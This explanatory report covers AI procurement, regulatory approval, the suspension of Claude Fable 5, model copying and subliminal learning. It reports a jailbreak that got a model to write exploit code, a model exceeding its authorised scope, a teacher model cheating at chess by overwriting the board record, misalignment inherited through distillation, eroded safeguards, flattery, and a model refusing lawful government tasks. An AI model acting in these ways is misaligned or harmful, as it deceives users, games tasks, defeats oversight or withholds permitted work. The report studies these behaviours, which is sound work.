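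Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, Business Today reports. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and as of 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant the rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

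### What happened to use

Civilian agencies acted quickly after the February order. HHS disabled Claude, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, began moving its internal chatbot Elsa from Claude to Gemini.

The Pentagon took longer, even though it had started the dispute. It used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks with Anthropic collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Systems on classified networks are presumably harder to replace than an office chatbot. On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that his department was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, which did not rule out other uses. In May he had described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security holes, as a separate matter that the whole government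 was handling.

Use of Claude elsewhere in government recovered and then grew. About 500 federal, state and local organisations now use Claude, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026). Anthropic says that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased about eightfold since February, and that use across federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year.

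Anthropic, the seller, published these figures to announce a sales agreement. It did not give the number of users in February, so an eightfold rise could mean 800 people or 800,000. Some users may have moved from Anthropic's ordinary business product to the government version, which would raise this count without adding any users overall. Anthropic also gave no monthly figures, so the size and length of the drop after the ban are unknown.

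The agreement of 27 October covers all three branches of the federal government as well as state, local and tribal governments, but it doesn't lift the Pentagon's ban. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the appeals court's ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of government. Other departments can therefore get Claude at a 40% discount, while Pentagon staff can't use the same model for defence work.

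### Whether the models could explain it

Agencies stopped using Claude for a reason unrelated to its price or its performance on tests. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The model was as capable on 28 February as it had been on 26 February, so a change in capability can't explain the decision.

Claude's behavior did matter, however. The court relied on the refusals Anthropic had trained into the model and on occasions when Claude had turned down government requests, even though Anthropic later resolved those issues. To a military buyer, a model that refuses a lawful task is a worse product for that task. Benchmarks don't measure this, so a model can improve on all of them and still become less acceptable to one of its largest potential customers.

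The restrictions alone don't explain the Pentagon's choice of supplier either. OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As stated, these limits look at least as strict as Anthropic's two. The difference may be in details such as who decides whether a use breaks the rules. Michael also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, restrictions that go well beyond the two Anthropic emphasises. Personal and political hostility may have contributed too, as Judge Lin's finding of retaliation suggests.

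The recovery is harder to interpret because Anthropic released several better models between February and October, the $1 price was still available, and civil servants were probably using more AI of every kind. To separate these causes, researchers would need monthly usage figures for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini at the same agencies. If use of all three grew about twentyfold, Anthropic's growth would reflect general demand rather than anything particular to Claude.

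Agency contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though no court has tested that estimate. Both statements could be true if most of the loss came from contractors and other private customers, or from future government work.

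### The HHS award for continuity

In October 2026, with the $1 offer about to end, HHS announced that it planned to buy Claude without a competition. It described the purchase as a six-month bridge to keep vital AI services running while it prepared a competition for longer contracts with several suppliers. HHS argued that only Claude could meet the requirement, which was to continue its existing use of Claude.

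Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, called this reasoning circular. Most assistants can do the tasks HHS listed, such as chat, drafting, summarising and data analysis. She took the notice as an admission that the department had become dependent on Claude, and said that HHS had negotiated badly if leaving was now too expensive. The end date had been public all along, and Anthropic had already extended it by a month.

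But the procurement lawyer David Timm points out in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* that HHS was "able to muddle through" during the recent ban on Claude, presumably with other models. The FDA's decision to start moving Elsa to Gemini also suggests that HHS could switch, at least for one tool. If Claude had been technically irreplaceable, the ban should have caused a visible crisis.

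Neither reading is fully convincing. Getting by without Claude may have meant a great deal of lost work that nobody measured, and HHS's return to Claude when it could also suggests that staff or managers preferred it to the alternatives. The most likely explanation, though, is that keeping the current supplier was the easiest way to avoid a gap, because running a competition takes months and HHS hadn't finished one. This does make switching harder, but the difficulty comes from the purchasing process rather than the model, and it would have protected any existing supplier.

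The award may also be small. HHS used a simplified procedure for purchases below $350,000. That sum would cover fewer than 4,000 people for six months at OpenAI's standard government licence fee of $15 a month, before token charges. Either HHS expected modest use, it expected a low price, or it chose the wrong procedure. Timm says a larger purchase would have needed a formal justification, which the notice lacked.

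Days later, GSA's new agreement let every agency keep buying Claude at a discount with no minimum order, so HHS may no longer have needed the bridge. Natalie Buda Smith, the chief AI officer at the Library of Congress, argues that agencies should budget for AI as they do for a utility, with running costs that continue after the trial. Agencies knew from the start when the $1 offer would expire, and one that had budgeted this way would have been better prepared.

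### GSA's draft AI clause

GSA also wants to change the terms on which agencies buy AI. In June 2026 it proposed a contract clause that would set rules on government data and require AI to follow "unbiased AI principles". It had considered adding an earlier version directly to the Multiple Award Schedule, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. Robles (2026) reports in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* that contractors thought the June draft was an improvement but still wanted changes.

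The main difficulty is a "flowdown" requirement, which obliges a contractor to pass the government's terms on to its own suppliers. This is simple enough if OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly, but harder if a contractor builds a document-search tool on an open-weight model it has downloaded. The model's publisher has no contract with the government, never sees the government's data and may not know the tool exists, so it can't promise to follow the clause. Read strictly, the clause would keep the tool out of government even if it ran entirely on government computers.

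Nvidia raised this objection in its comments on the proposal, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't control and asked GSA to withdraw the proposal. An industry coalition said contractors in this position can't guarantee a model's neutrality, stop its developer from having people review content, or make the developer disclose all the intermediate steps the clause would require.

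These companies have commercial reasons to object. Nvidia sells chips to organisations that run open models, and Palantir would have to accept more legal risk. Their practical objection still seems right, because a duty does little good if the party responsible can't carry it out. GSA could make whoever runs the model responsible for protecting data and testing outputs, and ask the publisher only for information it already has.

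Without such a change, the clause would favour developers that sell their own closed models directly. OpenAI and Google would benefit, yet both were among the more than 230 companies that signed a July letter defending open-weight models. If the clause excluded open-weight models, civil servants would rely on a narrower set of models than private developers do, for reasons largely unrelated to the models' performance.

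### Companies as buyers

A private company can change suppliers without publishing a notice or defending its choice to a rival supplier. Many have a second supplier ready, but in the Azure records from 2025, most companies with several models relied almost entirely on one. An approved second supplier may get little business until the first becomes unavailable, and then get a great deal, as Google did with Elsa.

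Defence contractors may have to stop using an AI system because of a customer's rules. The Pentagon's ban covers the use of Claude in carrying out a defence contract, but it isn't clear whether that includes an accounting or personnel system that supports the whole company. Contractors have been receiving requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and National Law Review predicts that some will remove them entirely rather than risk a mistake. If a company has 20,000 employees and 500 of them work on defence contracts, removing Claude everywhere affects 40 times as many people as removing it only for those 500. Anthropic's share prospectus warns that the government's view of the company could influence its commercial customers and partners in this way.

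Cost is probably a more common reason to move work to another model, as the limits on employees' AI use at Amazon, Uber and Walmart suggest. Suppose a company sends 80% of its requests to a model that costs a tenth as much per request and keeps its original model for the hardest 20%. Its bill falls by 72%, but the original supplier still receives 71% of what the company spends. If many companies divide their work like this, an expensive developer can keep most of the market's revenue after losing most of its requests.

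## Regulatory approval and restricted release

Buyers can choose only among the AI systems that regulators and developers let them use. Approval therefore limits how widely a system can be deployed, but actual use may fall far below that limit. For example, a product with FedRAMP authorisation may have no users in any US agency. The same gap exists on a larger scale in American medical software.

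### AI devices on the FDA's list

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States generally needs authorisation from the FDA. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, up from 1,451 at the end of 2025. The FDA warns that the list isn't complete. The agency finds devices by searching public summaries of its decisions for AI-related terms, so it can miss a product whose maker described it in other words.

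AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a July 2026 study of every AI device the FDA authorised up to the end of 2025. Authorisations clustered in specialties that rely on images, while many specialties that provide much of American medical care had few.

The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none of these devices uses generative AI or a large language model. Some may have been missed, because in 2025 the FDA was still using its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* to ask makers to mention language models in their summaries so that it could identify them later. Even so, people who ask ChatGPT or Claude about a medicine are almost certainly using a system that the FDA hasn't authorised as a medical device.

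### What insurance claims show

American doctors and hospitals bill for procedures using Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes. Some of these codes exist only for AI services, so each claim with one records a use of AI. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used these claims to measure how often doctors used AI devices after approval.

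Wu and colleagues searched a database of 11 billion insurance claims when the FDA had approved just over 500 AI devices. Only devices for two conditions, coronary artery disease and diabetic retinopathy (an eye disease caused by diabetes), had more than 10,000 claims. Use was much more likely in richer areas, in cities and near academic medical centres.

*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined claims from 2018 to 2023 for about 16 million adults with commercial insurance. It found 14,133 billed uses of AI for 8,272 patients, or about one adult in 1,900. Annual use rose from 335 services to 6,939. One test, which uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow through the heart's arteries, accounted for 75% of the total. The study searched for eleven kinds of service. If each counts as one system, the effective number of systems was between 1.6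 and 1.8, depending on how the remaining 25% was divided among the other ten.

These claims end in 2023, as do the Medicare claims in Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, so comparing them with the FDA's 2026 list would exaggerate the gap between approval and use. But the gap was large in 2023, and at the same growth rate the commercial figure would have reached only about 43,000 services a year by 2026.

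### Why payment codes matter

FDA authorisation lets a company sell a device, but it doesn't create a payment code or oblige an insurer to pay. Suppose a developer charges a hospital $500 for each scan its software reads, and the hospital performs 1,000 scans a year. If insurers pay nothing extra for the analysis, the software has to save the hospital $500,000 a year in staff time or other costs to pay for itself. If insurers pay $600 a scan for the same authorised software, the hospital makes $100,000 a year.

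A billing code doesn't guarantee payment either. Zhang and colleagues cite research on radiologists treating Medicare patients, which found that insurers refused a notable share of claims for the use of AI.

Billing codes also determine which uses researchers can see. A hospital may use AI that came inside a scanner, or install a program on its own computers, without sending an insurer a separate bill. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data may miss both. The claims therefore give a minimum count of AI use, and the heart test's 75% is a share of billed AI rather than of all medical AI. The test may lead because it is useful, because insurers pay for it, or because its rivals don't appear in the data.

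Zhang and colleagues suggest that stricter insurance plans may reduce the use of AI services, since only 12% of the patients who received them belonged to health maintenance organisations, which usually control access to specialists. But the paper doesn't give the percentage of all insured patients who were in those plans, and if that was also about 12%, the plans made no difference.

### China's register of generative AI

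In China, approval can determine which companies' models reach the public. A company must file a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, through its local office, if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026). An app that only calls a model already on file goes through a separate local registration.

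By 31 August 2026 the national regulator had 1,112 services on file, and local offices had registered another 731 apps and features, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The combined total of 1,843 is not a count of separate models. Several hundred registered apps may depend on a handful of popular models, and a fault in one would then appear in many products.

Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, according to the official notice in 钛媒体's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). That would help people trace a fault, although a model's name may not identify which dated version the app uses. The register doesn't show how many people use each service.

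### Apple's Chinese partner

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, arrived on American iPhones in 2024. China restricts foreign AI, so Apple had to work with Alibaba and Baidu to offer the features there, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). China's Cyberspace Administration announced on 15 July 2026 that it had put Apple's service on file, along with six others that run on phones, including Huawei's and OPPO's (TechNode, 2026).

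Apple still couldn't launch because it also needed permits from the industry ministry, which in October cleared Alibaba's Qwen language models and its image generator for use on iPhones. Developers in mainland China received a test version on 4 November and a third on 1 December, with the public release due that month, according to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). Four and a half months after the first approval, Apple had not released the features to the public. The first release will lack the new Siri and some image tools.

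Chinese rules limited Apple to Chinese suppliers for Apple Intelligence in China. By February 2025, Alibaba was reportedly building the main system, with Baidu in a smaller role (MacRumors, *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China*, 2026). About a year later, Apple adopted Google's Gemini as the basis for its models elsewhere but kept Alibaba's Qwen in China. The rules explain this difference better than capability does, because they excluded Gemini from the Chinese version however good it was.

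Apple's own models drive Apple Intelligence in mainland China, and users can call on Qwen from within Siri and the writing tools, according to Global Times' *Apple rolls out beta update with Apple Intelligence for Chinese mainland market*. PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* also points to a separate Apple model. A change to Qwen would therefore affect only the requests that reach it. Alibaba may have wider influence through censorship, because a change to its filtering could affect answers that Qwen didn't generate. In 2025, BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* reported that Alibaba would add a layer to Apple's on-device models to block material the government objects to.

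Restrictions like these also make it hard to tell which models Chinese users prefer. 鉅亨網's *中國生成式AI用戶突破6億 政策與技術雙引擎推動產業全面升級* reports that more than nine in ten of the country's 602 million generative AI users choose domestic models first, and attributes this to a better fit with local needs. That may be partly true, but the figure doesn't show how many users would choose foreign models if they were on sale.

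### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Governments can also withdraw access after a launch. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before letting any foreign national use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The rule covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

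The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The researchers had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

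Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also reports that government testers judged its safeguards extremely strong. But the government may have feared that a similar method would reveal more of what the underlying model could do. On either account, Fable 5 lost its users because it was more capable, since weaker models that did the same work in those tests stayed on sale.

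On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the number of requests people send to Fable 5 overstates how many it answers.

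Critics said the suspension gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). It lasted eighteen days, which matters when leading models last only months, but there is little sign of lasting damage. When teams on Vercel's gateway cut back on Fable 5 in August, their most common replacement was Anthropic's own Opus 5.

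Anthropic has since promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This is close to a system of approval before release, but it has no published standard that developers could plan for. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

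### OpenAI's limited releases

OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of vetted partners in June, also at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The choice of customers affects market share because approved companies get a better model weeks before their competitors.

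OpenAI later restricted models over its own safety concerns. In September, Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model. Later that month, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the October release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The first decision was a response to greater capability and the second to poor reliability, although a model that exceeds its instructions is more dangerous if it is also highly capable.

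### Where approval has little effect

The Commerce Department could stop people using Fable 5 because the model runs on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. It couldn't have stopped people using an open-weight model they had already downloaded. A government can still forbid companies to use such a model, and most large companies would probably obey. The June order also didn't bind foreign developers, so Anthropic's customers could have turned to a Chinese model during the suspension.

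China's controls have gaps too. The requirement to use local models applied only to Apple devices bought in China, according to BGR (2025), so an iPhone bought abroad would keep the ordinary version of Apple Intelligence. In the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to 植德律师事务所's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over seven times the number of services and apps on the national and local registers in August. Some of the 14,000 may have been registered but broken other rules, but many people were probably using products that no regulator had approved.

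Approval probably affects effective deployment more than the number of uses, because the organisations most likely to comply are often those where a wrong answer would do the most harm. A hospital or bank could be sued or lose its licence for using a forbidden system, while someone running a downloaded model at home risks very little.

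## Copying, and what copies inherit

Whether anyone can withdraw an AI system or correct a fault in it depends largely on how people have copied it. People can download a model's weights, alter them, or train another model on its outputs, and a developer can run more instances on its own computers.

| Kind of copying | What the copy contains | Main cost | Who controls it | Can the original developer recall it? |
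|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running more instances | The same weights, doing more work | Chips and electricity | Whoever runs the computers | Yes, if the developer or its partners run them |
| Downloading weights | All the weights | Storage, then hardware to run the model | Whoever downloads it | No |
| Making a derivative | Altered weights | Anything from a few minutes' computing to a large training run | Whoever makes it | Only if it runs on the developer's own service |
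| Distillation | Behaviour learned from outputs | Generating the outputs and training the new model | The new model's developer | No, but the developer can refuse further outputs |

One product can involve several kinds of copying. A company might download Qwen, fine-tune it on another model's answers and run a thousand instances of the result.

### How many instances can run at once

An instance is one running conversation or job. Thousands of instances can share a single set of weights in a computer's memory, so starting another takes only computing time. Instances that share weights all have the same faults, although their outputs differ because their instructions differ and each word is chosen partly at random.

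To produce one token, a model does about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Parameters are the individual weights, and many large models use only some of them for any one token. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion at a time, according to Lambert and Brand's *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open models. An upper estimate of the number of instances is therefore

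copies = computing power ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

A million of Nvidia's H100 chips have a combined rated speed of roughly 10²¹ operations a second. If each instance of a model writes 50 tokens a second, several times faster than people read, a model with 50 billion active parameters needs 5 trillion operations a second per instance. At their rated speed, the chips could run about 200 million instances of that model at once, or about 20 million instances of a model with 500 billion active parameters.

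The real numbers would be much lower. Chips rarely reach their rated speed when they generate text, because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory. Models also have to read their prompts. An agent that reads nine tokens for every one it writes needs about ten times as much computing per token written, or less if the provider has stored the results of an earlier reading of the same text. If the chips reached 30% of their rated speed and nothing was stored, the 200 million instances would fall to 6 million.

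Memory sets a separate limit, because the computer has to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. If each instance needed one gigabyte, a million chips could hold at most 80 million instances, and fewer once the model's weights were loaded. The formula also leaves out the extra work that long conversations require and the computing power the developer needs for training. It estimates only how many instances a developer could supply, so the actual number may be far smaller if few people want to use the model.

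Instances are the easiest copies to withdraw, as Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 showed. They also spread the fastest, because a developer can move its chips from an old model to a new one without building anything.

### Downloads that outlast use

Downloading a model puts a complete copy of its weights on a computer the developer doesn't control. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 takes up 671 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download in about an hour and a half. Running the model is more expensive, because just storing the weights in memory takes nine H100 GPUs.

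According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, and its licence may not restrain users much. The paper cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. A stolen copy of a closed model would be just as hard to recall. If a developer finds a fault in an open model, it can publish a corrected version, but the old one keeps running wherever nobody installs the replacement. The developer's leverage is therefore greatest at release.

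Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 open language models. By March 2026, Qwen had 942 million downloads, 46% of the total, and Meta's Llama was second with 476 million. But Meta's share of the tokens that open models processed on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August.

Cumulative downloads can't fall, which explains some of the difference but not all of it. Llama had 323.7 million downloads in September 2025 and still gained another 152 million over the next six months, after its measured share on OpenRouter had reached zero. That zero means only that no Llama model was among the ten busiest open models each month, because OpenRouter didn't give Lambert and Brand figures for any others.

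Many Llama models are also small enough for organisations to run on their own hardware, where OpenRouter can't count their use. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone had 152.4 million downloads by May 2026. Software tests made some of these downloads automatically, but others probably came from products that still depend on the model. An evaluator who looked only at OpenRouter in late 2025 would have missed those products.

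Lambert and Brand write that downloads correlate strongly with all their other measures of use. Llama and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash are exceptions. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it had 27.2% of OpenRouter's open-model tokens without a comparable number of downloads.

Qwen's lead comes mostly from small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Qwen has 44% of those. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A fault in a small Qwen model could therefore appear in a great many products, though each may do fairly simple work.

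### Families of derivative models

Making a derivative can be cheap because it doesn't require changing every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. LoRA trains two thin grids, one of 4,096 by *r* and the other of *r* by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. At a rank (*r*) of 8, the two grids contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the full layer.

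Developers increasingly build on Qwen. Lambert and Brand found that its share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. These figures exclude copies that only repackage a model for use on home computers.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives. Of the 18 that come directly from IBM's model, five are fine-tuned versions and the rest are compressed. Only two of the fine-tuned versions have derivatives of their own, but the family extends over five generations.

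Laufer and colleagues compared the information that developers publish about each model with that for its parent. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, usually to one with fewer restrictions. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence terms, yet when developers changed the licence, they most often switched to one without that requirement. Derivatives also tend to keep English but list fewer languages than their parents. Their documentation is about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of it contains a phrase such as "automatically generated".

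Two models with the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If developers made changes at random, the opposite should happen, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a parent from its child. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers tend to change models in the same direction. They may be right, but some of the resemblance could come from shared software that fills in the same labels and standard text for every model it fine-tunes.

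The comparison also covers only the models' labels. A model labelled as English-only may still answer well in Spanish, and Laufer and colleagues don't test whether faults in a parent's answers persist in its descendants. Some evidence suggests that safeguards are easily lost. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it, and standard tests often missed the change. A derivative can therefore have most of its parent's abilities but fewer of its protections, with less documentation to warn its users.

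### What passes through distillation

Distillation is the only one of the four that can copy a closed model without access to its weights. A student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. At the $25 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.6, 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost $1,250, plus the cost of training the student. The teacher's developer can forbid distillation in its terms or cut off a customer it suspects, but neither measure affects a student that is already trained.

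A student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in the training data, an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In one experiment, they told the teacher to love owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and fine-tuned the student on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than before.

Students also inherited misalignment, which is harmful behavior that a model's developers didn't intend. This happened when they were trained on numbers, code or step-by-step reasoning from a misaligned teacher, according to the summary in Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026).

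In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model, and so the same starting weights. The owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. Their mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, adjusting the student to imitate the teacher on almost any data also moves it closer to the teacher in other respects. The same adjustments have no such effect on a model with unrelated weights.

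*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complicated traits, always with the same base model for teacher and student. One teacher cheated in every game of chess against a computer opponent, for instance by overwriting the record of the board. A student trained only on that teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student did so on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names.

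Students learned only part of their teachers' skills. Training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting the letters in a phrase from 27% to 60%, compared with the teacher's 95%. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to predict the outputs of an arbitrary mathematical function. Its student learned some of the function when trained on the teacher's probabilities for possible next words, but only the format of the answers when trained on the text alone. Ordinary customers of a closed model usually get the text and few or no probabilities, so subliminal learning may be stronger inside the company that owns the teacher.

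Researchers disagree about how common the effect is outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the student's weights instead of a low-rank add-on. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about animals when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, and in 13% when the test had no opening instructions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the effect was typically absent when the researchers trained every weight and strong when they used low-rank add-ons.

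Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to both conditions. A preference passed to a small model, Pythia-160M, even when they trained all its weights. It also passed between models with different starting weights, but much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point.

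Tang and colleagues got more consistent transfer between different models when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears passed in 26 of these 30 pairings. The student can learn this preference directly, because a teacher that has it also gives the word "bear" a higher probability. In a test with two sizes of Pythia, almost nothing passed from the smaller to the larger once the researchers removed animal names from the calculation.

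Subliminal learning is therefore real but conditional, and most of the evidence concerns simple preferences in fairly small models. But the conditions that favour it are common among open models. Someone who uses LoRA to fine-tune a Qwen model on answers from another version of the same model meets both conditions. A company that distills a rival's closed model into its own probably starts from a different base model, so its model is less likely to pick up hidden traits, though it can still copy any habit that shows in the rival model's answers.

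Checking the training data isn't enough to prevent a student model from inheriting its teacher's misalignment. Askin and colleagues misaligned a teacher by training it on bad advice, then used it to train students on harmless prompts. The students became misaligned even when they wrote the answers themselves and the teacher only scored the words. The effect was stronger than when students trained on the teacher's text. Training with an aligned teacher in the same way restored alignment. A developer that wants to know what a student might inherit should therefore test the teacher and record which model it was.

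### Selection and transmission

A trait can become more common because the systems that have it gain users, or because systems change from one version to the next. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 for use in biology, separates these two causes. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* describes it as an identity that holds for any two groups of things at different times. Researchers have applied it to learning and culture, and *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies it to language.

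Let *z* be how strongly a system shows some trait, and *w* its use in the next period divided by its use now. A system whose use doubles has a *w* of 2. Let Δ*z* be the difference in the trait between the system and its successor. A bar marks an average across all systems, weighted by their current shares of use. Dividing the standard form in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) by average growth gives

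Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here E means a weighted average. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of the product *wz* minus the product of the averages of *w* and *z*. It is positive when systems with more of the trait grow faster.

The equation follows from how shares change. A system with share *q* now will have share *q* × *w*/*w̄* in the next period, and its trait will be *z* + Δ*z*. Multiplying the new share by the new trait, summing over all systems and subtracting the old average leaves the two terms on the right. The first is selection and the second is transmission. *Price's equation made clear* describes them as the change from shifting frequencies and the change from everything else.

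Suppose three systems share a market, and the trait is flattery, measured as the percentage of answers that tell users what they want to hear instead of the truth. Use of the third system doubles, while use of the other two stays the same.

| | Share before | Flattery rate | *w* | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 50% | 10% | 1 | 41.7% |
| System 2 | 30% | 20% | 1 | 25.0% |
| System 3 | 20% | 30% | 2 | 33.3% |

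The average flattery rate (*z*) starts at 17%. Average growth (*w*) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The average of *w* times *z* is 5 + 6 + 12 = 23 percentage points, so the covariance is 23 − 1.2 × 17 = 2.6. Dividing by 1.2 gives a selection term of about 2.2 points. The average therefore rises to 19.2%, even though no system has become more flattering.

Now suppose the developer of System 3 trains its successor to reduce flattery to 20% of answers. Then Δ*z* is −10 points for that system and zero for the others. The transmission term is 0.2 × 2 × (−10) / 1.2, or about −3.3 points, and the average falls to 15.8%. The developer could have cancelled the effect of selection by reducing System 3's rate only to 23.5%.

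The transmission term gives more weight to systems whose use grows. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* includes a biological example in which very sick animals would pass on altered traits if they reproduced, but they never do, so the alteration has no effect on the population. Similarly, if everybody stops using a model, retraining it doesn't change the average. Cutting System 3's flattery rate by 10 points would have lowered the average by only 2 points if its use had not doubled.

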